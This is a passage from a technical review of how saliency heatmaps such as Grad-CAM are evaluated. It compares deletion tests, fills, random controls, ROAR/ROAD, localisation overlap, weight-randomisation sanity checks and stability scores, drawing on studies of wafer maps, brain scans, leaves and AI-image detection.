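which rounds off the corner where ReLU switches on. A smaller $\beta$ gives a rounder curve. With $\beta$ = 0.9 on Imagenette, the plain gradient's expected frequency fell from 0.390 to 0.202, and Grad-CAM's gap shrank from 0.097 to 0.025. The plain gradient became less grainy without any filtering, although this requires training a new network and so can't explain one that is already in use.

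### What finer maps gain

Using earlier layers, which have more cells, is a more direct way to add detail. Grad-CAM's averaged weights tend to work poorly there, so Layer-CAM weights each cell by its own gradient. Englebert and colleagues introduced Poly-CAM, which combines maps from early and late layers into one detailed heatmap.

SVD-Fusion CAM, a method from Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, keeps only the strongest spatial patterns in the gradient and adds maps from two layers. On brain scans, it combined an 8 × 8 map with a 30 × 30 map. The researchers measured how often the hottest point fell inside the tumour.

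| Tumour type | Average area | Cells covered (8 × 8) | Grad-CAM | SVD-Fusion, 8 × 8 only | SVD-Fusion, both grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pituitary | 1.41% | 0.90 | 1.3% | 7.3% | 27.7% |
| Glioma | 3.86% | 2.47 | 9.4% | 14.6% | 23.6% |
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 2.98 | 46.9% | 53.4% | 75.1% |

A point chosen at random would hit a pituitary tumour about 1.4% of the time, so Grad-CAM did no better than chance on these. Adding the finer grid nearly quadrupled SVD-Fusion's success rate. But resolution is only part of the explanation. Gliomas and meningiomas cover similar numbers of cells, yet Grad-CAM found meningiomas five times as often as gliomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue, so the network may use evidence outside the marked tumour.

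On photographs of everyday objects, the finer grid raised the hit rate by 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those covering more than 35%. Across both image sets, fusion stopped helping somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the predicted threshold of four.

Combining layers does not help every method. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined the same layers using one weight per channel, as Grad-CAM does, the hit rate on brain scans fell by 1.8 points, whereas using a separate weight for each cell raised it by 17.5 points. All these gains are in localisation, so they don't show that the finer maps are better at ranking pixels by their importance to the network.

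Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reports large gains on the deletion test itself. The method turns each channel of the last layer into a full-size picture:

1. Take one channel's activations and pass them backwards through the network's derivatives for the given image, down to the pixels.
2. At each stage, normalise the signal and apply a learned scale and offset. Training adjusts these so that the channel pictures together reproduce the original image.
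3. Add up the channel pictures, each multiplied by its weight for the class.
4. Use the size of the result at each pixel as the heatmap.

On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, this gave a Deletion AUC of 0.164 with ConvNeXt-Base, compared with 0.409 for the best of three class activation methods, which included Grad-CAM. The Insertion AUC was 0.762, compared with 0.628 for the best of the three. On photographs of pets, the method improved on the best alternative by 0.187 on deletion and 0.071 on insertion. Shu does not report random orderings, so it's unclear whether the older methods beat chance on these images.

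The channel pictures also suggest why fine detail can be recovered. Most of them contain the whole scene, including the background. For the correct class on CUB-200, 42.5% of the energy in the channels with positive weights was on the bird, and the share was the same for those with negative weights. When Shu added the two groups together, much of the shared background cancelled out and the share on the bird rose to 72.2%. Grad-CAM also adds channels with positive and negative weights, but it does so on the coarse grid, before any fine detail is recovered.

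Resolution alone may not explain the gain, because the method also replaces Grad-CAM's enlargement step with a path back through the network. This path may correct misplaced evidence as well as sharpen the map.

### Separating coarseness from misplacement

A simple experiment could separate the two causes on wafer maps. RISE's rankings score well there, so the test would average each RISE map within its four quadrants and enlarge the resulting 2 × 2 map as Grad-CAM does. If the Deletion AUC stayed far below the random score of about 0.5, the coarse grid could not be the main reason for Grad-CAM's failure. If it rose to nearly 0.5, coarseness alone could explain the failure.

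Running this test separately for each class would be especially useful, since a 2 × 2 map should do well on Loc wafers and poorly on Donut wafers. The test needs no new training and, once the RISE maps exist, only about 20 runs of the network per image. Jia and colleagues instead suggest repeating the experiment with 128 × 128 images, which would give Grad-CAM a 4 × 4 grid but require new networks that might rely on different evidence. The same averaging test on Shu's bird heatmaps, using 7 × 7 cells, would show how much of the drop from 0.409 to 0.164 depends on detail finer than a cell.

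## What replaces the deleted pixels, and in what shape they are removed

The deletion test itself can also make Grad-CAM tie with or lose to a random ordering, because a network's confidence depends on how natural the altered image looks as well as on how much evidence remains. The fill and the shape of the deleted area both affect how natural the image looks. Deleting in random order removes single pixels all over the image, while deleting in the order given by a Grad-CAM heatmap removes connected regions. The random control therefore usually differs from the heatmap in the shape of the deleted area as well as in information.

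### Images unlike the training set

A classifier learns from intact images, but halfway through a deletion test, half the pixels are black, grey or blurred, and nothing in training determined how the network should respond to such an image. Its confidence may fall because the deleted pixels contained evidence for the class, or because the holes and their edges produce activations that never occurred in training. Comparing a heatmap with a random ordering cancels out the second effect only if both orderings disturb the image equally.

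*endoExplain* notes that filling deleted pixels with a mean colour can also change the texture and remove evidence against the class. On its high-score images, random deletion lowered the polyp logit more than deletion guided by any heatmap did, so a drop in the logit doesn't show that a heatmap found the evidence.

Networks can also react to changes in texture that remove no part of the picture. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a detector to tell real product photographs from AI-generated ones. They scored 3,000 photographs under eight encoding histories, including the original file and several JPEG and WebP settings. The detector's decision changed under at least one encoding history for 33.0% of the images. It is probably more sensitive to such changes than a network that recognises dogs, because it looks for subtle traces of image generation.

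The disturbance caused by deleting pixels can also hide real differences between orderings. If deleting any 5% of the image drops the network's confidence from 1 to 0, every ordering scores 0.025 in a 20-step deletion test, so a perfect heatmap scores no better than a random ordering.

A heatmap can also score no better than a random ordering because the model's output barely changes when pixels are removed. An earlier version of Kuturin and colleagues' detector classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real, and none of the 17 kinds of map they tested on it beat a random one. On the later version, 12 of the same 17 did, so the earlier tie was due to the detector.

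### Scattered pixels and compact regions

Scattered deletion affects far more of the image than its area suggests. The first filters in ResNet-18 read windows of 7 × 7 pixels. If the test has deleted a random share $f$ of the pixels, the chance that a window is still intact is

$$(1-f)^{49}$$

A single deleted square affects only the windows that overlap it. The table compares the two for a 224 × 224 image and also includes randomly placed blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, the size of one ResNet-18 cell.

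| Share of image deleted | Windows affected by scattered pixels | Windows affected by random blocks | Windows affected by one square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | at most 7% | 6% |
| 10% | 99% | at most 14% | 12% |
| 20% | almost 100% | at most 28% | 22% |

These figures measure how widely the damage spreads but not how severe it is. A single missing pixel may change a filter's output only slightly, and later layers can average out some of the noise.

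An extreme case shows how a perfect heatmap can lose. Suppose a network's probability equals the share of the object's windows that are still intact. The object fills a quarter of the image, and the heatmap ranks exactly that quarter first. Deleting it piece by piece lowers the probability from 1 to 0 over the first quarter of the test, for a Deletion AUC of about 0.125. Deleting random pixels gives

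$$\int_0^1 (1-f)^{49}\,df=\frac{1}{50}=0.02$$

The random ordering wins easily, although it contains no information about the object. If the control deletes random 32 × 32 blocks instead, its score is about 0.44, and the same heatmap wins by a wide margin. (The score is slightly below 0.5 because some windows overlap several blocks.)

The effect is strongest when the evidence fills the image. In this simplified network, any compact ordering would then score about 0.5, while random pixels would still score 0.02. This could explain why random deletion beat Grad-CAM on the plant leaves in *AgroVisNet*. The random score there was 0.225, so the real network was much less sensitive to missing pixels than the simplified one, but even a weaker effect could make Grad-CAM score worse than random where the two would otherwise tie.

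Scattered deletions are a less likely explanation for the wafer map results. Random orderings scored about 0.5 there, and RISE's smooth maps beat them by a wide margin. Ordinary wafers also contain scattered failed chips, so the networks may have learned to tolerate some scattered changes.

The insertion test can also help check whether shape explains a poor deletion result, provided both tests use the same fill. If compact shapes preserve confidence better than scattered pixels, an uninformative compact ordering will score higher than random on both tests, which is worse on deletion and better on insertion. The two margins will be about equal if the ordering and its reverse are equally likely. On wafer maps, DenseNet121's heatmaps were worse than random by 0.036 on deletion but better by only 0.007 on insertion, so shape explains little of the deletion result. The leaf results were also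 worse than random on deletion and better on insertion, but those two tests probably used different fills.

### Tests that delete whole patches

Nobody appears to have compared Grad-CAM with both scattered pixels and random blocks on the same network. The closest experiment is Muzellec and colleagues' test of random maps, where smooth blobs scored 0.067 worse on deletion than the same blobs with their pixels scattered.

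*NObSP* used both single pixels and patches to evaluate Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and its own method, NObSP-CAM. The single-pixel test correlated each heatmap's values with the change in output. Across three networks and three image sets, every correlation was between −0.036 and 0.069.

The patch test divided each image into square patches and replaced them with zeros in ten steps, starting with the patch that had the highest average heatmap value. For inputs of 224 pixels, the patches were 32 pixels wide, the width covered by one cell of a 7 × 7 map. *NObSP* calls the result Region Deletion AUC. It measures the area under the drop in probability, so higher is better, unlike the usual Deletion AUC.

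| Method | Mean Region Deletion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.606 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.597 |
| NObSP-CAM | 0.594 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.572 |

These means cover 24 combinations of network and image set, and the differences are small. The two tests also use different measures, a correlation and an area, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from deleting patches.

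*NObSP* did not report a score for randomly ordered patches. On Imagenette, Grad-CAM scored between 0.444 and 0.454 on three of the four networks. Random patches would score 0.5 if confidence fell in proportion to the evidence removed, but less if the network could recognise an object from any of several parts. Grad-CAM's scores on these three networks could therefore be better or worse than random.

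Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, also divided the image into the same grid as the feature maps. They deleted each region by replacing it with a heavily blurred copy, to avoid adding artefacts. They note that if confidence stays high for one group of images, the objects may fill most of the frame or the network may be using the background. Deleting the same regions in random order would be a natural control, because the region size and fill would be the same.

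### Detecting AI-generated photographs

Kuturin and colleagues' detector combines a vision transformer with hand-designed pixel statistics. They tested it on 60 fully generated photographs and on 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. In the fully generated photographs, the evidence is probably widespread, because traces of generation can occur anywhere in the frame.

Each image was divided into patches, and the highest-ranked patches were replaced with blurred ones. The table shows how much more the detector's score fell, on average, than it did with a random map, with 95% intervals in brackets. The centre map is a blob in the middle of the frame that does not depend on the detector.

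| Map | Edited photographs | Generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | +0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Attention Rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Centre map | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |

Grad-CAM and the centre map were indistinguishable from random on the edited photographs but worse than random on the generated ones. This would be expected if deleting one compact region leaves most of the widespread evidence intact. The random map deleted patches rather than single pixels, so scattering can matter even when the pieces are larger.

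The evidence for this is weak, though. Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with random on two sets of images, which gives 34 intervals. Even if no map differed from random, we would expect about one interval to fall entirely below zero, and the centre map's only just does. The Grad-CAM result also comes from 51 of 60 images, because the maps for the other nine were invalid.

Other methods beat random on both sets, so it is possible to beat a scattered control. RISE and occlusion had the largest leads, but they may have benefited from the protocol. Kuturin and colleagues point out that occlusion builds its map by blurring parts of the image, which is also how their test deletes them. On the earlier detector, they changed the test's fill from blurring to the mean colour, and this reversed the sign of the advantage for a family of region-based methods. They did not repeat this check on the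 later detector.

### The blurred fill on wafer maps

Jia and colleagues found a similar dependence on the fill when they repeated the deletion test on one trained network of each type, replacing pixels with a blurred copy of the wafer instead of zeros.

| Network and heatmap | Deletion AUC, zero fill | Deletion AUC, blurred fill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.472 |
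| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.260 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.073 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.137 |

Both transformers scored better than both convolutional networks when deleted pixels were replaced with zeros, but this order reversed when they were replaced with blurred values. However, three of the four scores with blurring lie between 0.681 and 0.700, a range no wider than the likely sampling error. It is clearer that Attention Rollout lost its large lead and that ResNet18+CBAM moved into first place.

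Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips may leave much of the defect visible. Their blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. This leaves about 96% of the original contrast at the centre of a round, solid cluster 15 pixels wide, but only about 13% in a scratch one pixel wide. Ranking the pixels of a large cluster first may therefore do little to improve a heatmap's score, because the blur removes so little of the cluster.

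Blurred wafer maps are not natural inputs either. Jia and colleagues resized the maps in a way that preserved their three codes, but blurring produces values between those codes. The slight noise added to the images during training is unlikely to have prepared the networks for large areas of intermediate values.

Without a random ordering for the blurred fill, these scores can't show which heatmaps beat chance. The test now ends with a fully blurred wafer, which the network may still classify with some confidence. If deleting pixels in random order lowered ViT-Tiny's probability in a straight line from 0.95 to 0.40, for example, the random ordering would score about 0.68, close to Attention Rollout's 0.693. The final probability could also differ between networks, which would change their ranking even if their heatmaps were equally good.

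Jia and colleagues reported only deletion scores for this fill, so the difference between insertion and deletion can't replace the missing control. Testing one random ordering on all 198 images would take about 4,000 runs of each network, much less computation than the RISE comparison.

### Retraining with ROAR

Another approach is to make deleted images familiar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

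1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for several shares, and compare the results with those for random pixels.

A larger fall in accuracy suggests that the heatmap ranked more useful pixels first. The new network was trained throughout on images with mean-coloured holes, so such images should no longer fall outside its training distribution.

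But ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the one the heatmap was meant to explain. Suppose the original network recognises a dog by its ears and ignores its equally distinctive muzzle. A faithful heatmap highlights the ears. Once they are deleted, the retrained network can learn to use the muzzle, so its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information to learn the class, not which pixels the original network used.

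The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues, who proposed an alternative to ROAR in 2022, identified this as a major problem. On wafer maps, a perfect heatmap for Edge-Ring would highlight the ring of failed chips, and deleting those pixels would leave a ring-shaped hole. The new network could recognise the class from the hole, so the perfect heatmap would get a poor score. DenseNet121's actual heatmaps could cause the same problem, because their hottest corner tends to depend on the class.

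ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Testing the five methods in *endoExplain* and a random control at five deletion levels, with three training runs each, would mean training 90 networks. ROAR scores each method over a whole set of images, so it doesn't show which individual heatmaps are misleading.

### Filling from neighbouring pixels with ROAD

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), keeps the original network and uses a less conspicuous fill. Each deleted pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise:

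$$x=\frac16\sum_{\text{direct}}x_n+\frac1{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}}x_n+\varepsilon$$

The four direct neighbours share an edge with the pixel, the four diagonal ones touch its corners, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Where several deleted pixels touch, ROAD solves their equations together, so values from the edge of the hole spread smoothly into the middle. It aims to make deleted pixels hard to identify, which reduces both the disturbance and the information in the shape of the hole. ROAD requires no retraining.

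ROAD works less well for large holes. A wide area filled smoothly from its edges lacks the normal fine texture, and the added noise does not restore it. The network may still react to the smoothness. On wafer maps, averaging would also produce values between the three codes.

The fill also affects scattered and compact deletion differently. After random deletion of 20% of the pixels, a deleted pixel still has 6.4 intact neighbours on average, so the fill can often recover something close to its original value. In the middle of a large hole, all the neighbours are missing. ROAD can therefore remove the advantage of scattered deletion and even reverse it, because deleting random pixels removes very little information. Even a centre map may then easily beat random pixels under ROAD.

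Generative models can fill holes more realistically, but they can introduce new evidence. Kuturin and colleagues could not use one because its output would contain the traces their detector is designed to find. For locally edited photographs, the matching pixels from the original picture would be a better fill.

### A fair set of controls

No single fill avoids all these problems, so a heatmap needs several controls. Four alternative orderings would separate the main explanations.

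| Control | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Random single pixels | Whether the heatmap beats the usual baseline |
| Random blocks the size of a feature-map cell | Whether scattered deletion explains the result |
| A centre map | Whether favouring the middle of the image is enough |
| The same heatmap, shifted | Whether the location of the hot regions matters |

The random blocks should follow the feature-map grid, and the test should delete each block completely before moving to the next. A 7 × 7 feature map gives 49 blocks. The wafer networks' 2 × 2 grid gives only four, so the test could run all 24 possible orderings.

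The shifted heatmap keeps the shape of the hot regions but moves them. It keeps most of its smoothness if the original grid is shifted by whole cells, wrapping around at the edges, and then enlarged. Averaging over all possible shifts gives every cell each rank equally often. This control is imperfect because a shift can split a region across the border. A heatmap borrowed from another image avoids this, but both heatmaps may tend to be hot in the centre or the same corner.

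If Grad-CAM scores worse than random pixel orderings but better than random blocks and shifted copies of its own heatmaps, its ranking probably contains useful information that the usual test hides. If it scores only as well as the shifted copies, there is no evidence that the positions of its hot regions matter, even if it scores better than random pixels.

A faithfulness test should run every ordering with at least two fills, such as the mean colour and a blurred copy of the image. If the heatmap scores better than random orderings with one fill but worse with another, the result depends on the fill as much as on the heatmap.

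The comparison should be made image by image. For image $i$, the heatmap's advantage is

$$d_i=\text{Deletion AUC}_i(\text{control})-\text{Deletion AUC}_i(\text{heatmap})$$

The 95% interval for the mean difference is roughly the observed mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Some images keep a high probability under every ordering, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared variation. Suppose there are 200 images, each score has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The interval is then about ±0.022, compared with ±0.049 if the analysis ignores the pairing. *NObSP* used paired comparisons to detect a difference of only 0.011 between Grad-CAM and its own method.

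Related images need to be resampled together in this calculation. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited photographs of only 217 distinct scenes, and resampling whole scenes instead of individual photographs widened their intervals by 4.8% to 63.7%. Frames from one colonoscopy and wafers from one production lot also need to be resampled together.

The full set of controls is practical to run. Five random pixel orderings, five random block orderings, five shifts, a centre map and the heatmap itself make 17 orderings. With 20 steps and two fills, the deletion test takes 680 runs of the network per image, about a sixth of the 4,000 that Jia and colleagues used to compute one RISE map.

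## What visual appeal, localisation scores and weight randomisation show

Instead of a deletion test, many papers support their heatmaps with example pictures, a measure of overlap with a hand-outlined object, or a check that the heatmap changes when the network's weights are randomised. A heatmap can do well on all three and still rank pixels no better than chance, because none of them measures how the network's output changes when pixels are removed.

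### Heatmaps laid over the image

Papers usually print a heatmap as a semi-transparent layer over the image, which makes it easy to mistake detail in the image for detail in the heatmap. Jia and colleagues noticed this on their wafer maps. ResNet18+CBAM's Grad-CAM heatmaps showed a blob that hardly moved from one defect to another, and most of the variation visible in the overlays came from the wafer image underneath.

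The near-zero rank correlations between the convolutional networks' heatmaps and the failed chips fit this, and Swin-Tiny's was no better, at 0.042. Attention Rollout's 0.318 is better than it looks, because a chip has either failed or not, and a ranking cannot correlate perfectly with only two values. If a share $p$ of the pixels are failed chips, the highest possible correlation is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

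or 0.52 when failed chips cover 10% of the image.

Rollout's maps were also less polished, with small, high-contrast spots instead of smooth blobs. A closer visual match to the defect did not reliably mean a better deletion score. On Loc wafers the spots sat on the cluster of failed chips, while on Donut wafers they were scattered and did not clearly outline the ring. Yet Donut had the better (lower) Deletion AUC, 0.091 compared with 0.246 for Loc. This doesn't prove that the Donut maps were more faithful, because random orderings may also score differently on the two classes.

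A map can fall on the right object and still reveal little about whether the prediction is correct. In all eight example pictures in *AgroVisNet*, the leaf classifier's map peaked on the leaf. In five misclassified images, the maps for the correct class and the wrongly predicted class both fell on the same leaf, so someone looking at the wrong class's map would have had no reason to doubt the prediction.

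Looking at heatmaps is still a good way to find obvious faults. Blank maps and blobs that stay in the same place from image to image are easy to spot when the raw maps for many images appear side by side, without the images underneath.

### Overlap with the marked object

MVTec AD comes with outlines of the defects, so Jia and colleagues could measure how well each heatmap matched them. They used intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the highlighted region and the defect overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1.

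| Network and its main method | IoU, main method | IoU, RISE | Deletion AUC, main method | Deletion AUC, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.165 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.206 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.244 | 0.116 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the highest IoU in the table but the worst Deletion AUC of the four main methods. Differences between the networks could explain part of that contrast, but within every network, the method that overlapped the defects better also had the worse Deletion AUC.

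The IoU scores depend heavily on how much of the heatmap counts as highlighted. Jia and colleagues list a cut-off at the 50th percentile, which highlights half the image. Even if that half contains the whole defect, the IoU can't exceed twice the defect's share of the image. A defect covering 5% of the image could score at most 0.10, and a random half would score about 0.05. Rollout's average of 0.244 would therefore require defects to cover at least 12% of the image on average. If the defects are smaller, the cut-off used must have been different, such as half the map's maximum value.

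#### When the network uses the background

A correct heatmap should score badly on localisation if the network relies on something other than the object. Suppose a network recognises boats by the water around them. The boat covers 20% of the image, and all the evidence the network uses is in a patch of water covering another 10%. The predicted probability of "boat" falls from 1 to 0 in proportion to the evidence deleted.

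| Map | Hottest point on the boat? | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Water patch first | No | 0.05 |
| Random ordering | 20% of the time | 0.50 |
| Boat first, then the rest at random | Yes | 0.60 |

The heatmap that always highlights the boat ranks the evidence less accurately than a random ordering does. The glioma study by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues may be a milder case of the same problem, if their network relies partly on the swelling around the tumour.

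The same ambiguity affects comparisons with doctors. Researchers tested Grad-CAM on 668 chest X-rays, using a combination of 30 networks. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten conditions, and three others marked the X-rays independently. For nine of the ten conditions, Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped the reference outlines less than the three radiologists' markings did. The heatmap's hottest point fell inside an enlarged heart 90% of the time, compared with 97% for the radiologists. For lung lesions, which are small, the figures were 22% and 86%. Without a deletion test, these results can't show whether the heatmaps were misleading or the networks had used other parts of the X-ray.

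#### Localisation by chance

A localisation score also needs a chance level. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, trained on photographs of crop leaves. The hottest point fell on the leaf in 95.8% of 380 test images. But the leaf covered 60% of the frame on average, so a random point would land on it 60% of the time. On diseased leaves, the hottest point fell on a lesion in 32.0% of images, compared with 15.6% by chance. (*FedXCrop* identified lesions by their colour, which is only a rough guide.)

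Localisation scores are the right measure when a heatmap is meant to find the object, for example to guide an inspector to a defect. They are evidence of faithfulness only when there is separate evidence that the network depends on the object. One way to get that evidence is to build images in which only the object predicts the label.

### The weight randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They had noticed that some heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network at all. Their main test checks whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned:

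1. Compute the heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the final layer with random values and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue down through the network, one layer or block at a time, until all the weights are random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

If the heatmap hardly changes when the network's weights are randomised, it can't explain what the network learned. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained the same architecture on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

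Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed nearly the same however many layers had random weights. This weakens the evidence from the human studies in the original Grad-CAM paper, which used Guided Grad-CAM. The workers' preference for VGG-16's heatmaps over AlexNet's may partly reflect the networks' different architectures rather than what they had learned.

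Grad-CAM's pass on the weight randomisation test also depends on how similarity is measured. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

#### What a pass leaves open

Passing the weight randomisation test shows that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. Suppose a program uses the weights to seed a random number generator and outputs the resulting noise as the heatmap. New weights produce completely different noise, so the program passes, but its Deletion AUC is on average the same as the random control's.

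A map that doesn't depend on the image can also pass the weight randomisation test. It passes if new weights move a blob from one corner to another, even if each set of weights puts the blob in the same corner for every image. Jia and colleagues did not run this test on the wafer networks, but a pass would not have ruled out maps that highlight the same corners for every image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise can even get the best possible score. One factor in the SSIM of two patches $A$ and $B$ is

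$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Independent noise has a covariance of zero on average, which makes the similarity very low. A method can therefore improve its score by adding noise to its heatmaps.

Their second objection is that randomising the top layers should not completely change a good heatmap. The lower layers stay intact, so any part of the image they ignore can't affect the output. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues' theorem covers two equally large groups of activations with random weights, one group at least five times as strong as the other. It gives the weaker group at most about a 6% chance of overtaking a positive contribution from the stronger one.

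Grad-CAM multiplies feature maps by channel weights. Randomising only the classifier changes the channel weights but not the feature maps, so a cell where no channel is active stays at zero.

Binder and colleagues also compared the weight randomisation results with a deletion-style test that replaced patches with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain pixel gradients and integrated gradients on weight randomisation but clearly better on the patch test. They conclude that weight randomisation can show whether the weights affect a heatmap at all, but should not be used to rank methods.

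The test's outcome also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), built images containing two objects and trained one network to label the first object and another to label the second. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Because the researcher knows which object determines the label, they can tell whether a map is wrong as well as whether it is insensitive.

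### Passing one test and failing another

In *AgroVisNet*, the leaf network's Grad-CAM maps passed the weight randomisation test even though they had done worse than random pixel orderings on the deletion test. They passed because they became nearly uniform when the researchers randomised the classifier and the last stage of the network.

*FedXCrop* found that SmoothGrad was less sensitive than Grad-CAM to randomising the classifier's weights, but had the better Deletion AUC, at 0.294 against 0.393 (lower is better). With only the classifier randomised, SmoothGrad's maps had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation rose to 0.81 when the last feature block was also randomised, and fell to 0.32 only after further blocks were randomised.

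SmoothGrad's advantage may come partly from deleting scattered pixels instead of compact regions. Grad-CAM had a slightly better Insertion AUC than SmoothGrad (0.783 against 0.759). *FedXCrop* did not test random orderings, so its results don't show whether either method beat chance.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on brain scans. The table shows how often the hottest point fell inside the tumour, the correlation between maps before and after randomising the classifier, and the Deletion AUC.

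| Method | Hottest point in tumour | Correlation after randomisation | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion, both grids | 43.3% | 0.280 | 0.510 |
| Layer-CAM | 30.7% | 0.920 | 0.492 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 0.265 | 0.442 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.6% | 0.683 | 0.515 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 0.330 | 0.465 |
| Eigen-CAM | 12.2% | 1.000 | 0.556 |

Layer-CAM located tumours better than the other existing methods, but its maps hardly changed when the network could no longer classify. Layer-CAM uses only positive gradients, so its maps tend to follow overall activation strength. It probably found tumours because they produce strong activations, regardless of how the classifier uses them. Eigen-CAM's correlation of 1.000 is guaranteed because it never uses the classifier's weights.

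SVD-Fusion was the best at finding tumours and passed the weight randomisation test. Its Insertion AUC was also better than Grad-CAM's, at 0.847 against 0.823, but its Deletion AUC was worse. The study did not test a random ordering either, so its deletion scores only show how the methods compare with each other.

The correlations also need a baseline, because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues took absolute values, which average above zero even for unrelated maps. The average is about 0.1 for two maps with 64 independent random cells, and 0.5 for maps with only four, as on the wafer networks. Smoother maps have a higher average. Comparing the trained network's heatmaps for different images would give a more realistic baseline.

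### Stability scores

Some papers also report stability, which measures how little a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. Jia and colleagues rotated each wafer image by up to 15 degrees, shifted it by up to 3 pixels or added slight noise. They computed the cosine similarity between the old and new heatmaps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern.

| Network and heatmap | Mean stability | Deletion AUC |
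|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.893 | 0.432 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.891 | 0.525 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.845 | 0.211 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.834 | 0.495 |

Attention Rollout had by far the best Deletion AUC but only the third-highest stability. A constant map would score a perfect 1 for stability because it never changes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that DenseNet121's maps may be stable because they are insensitive to the details that drive the prediction.

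High scores also mean less than they seem to, because heatmap values are never negative, which keeps the cosine similarity high even for unrelated maps. Two maps of independent random values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, not far below the 0.834 for ResNet18+CBAM.

The score can penalise a correct map. If a thin scratch moves by 3 pixels, a map that follows it exactly may no longer overlap the original map, giving a similarity of zero, because Jia and colleagues' formula does not move the second map back before comparing the two. Reversing the shift or rotation first would raise the scores of maps that follow the defect and lower those of blobs that stay in one corner. Even then, a high score would show only that the map responds consistently to small changes, since an edge detector would also follow the scratch.
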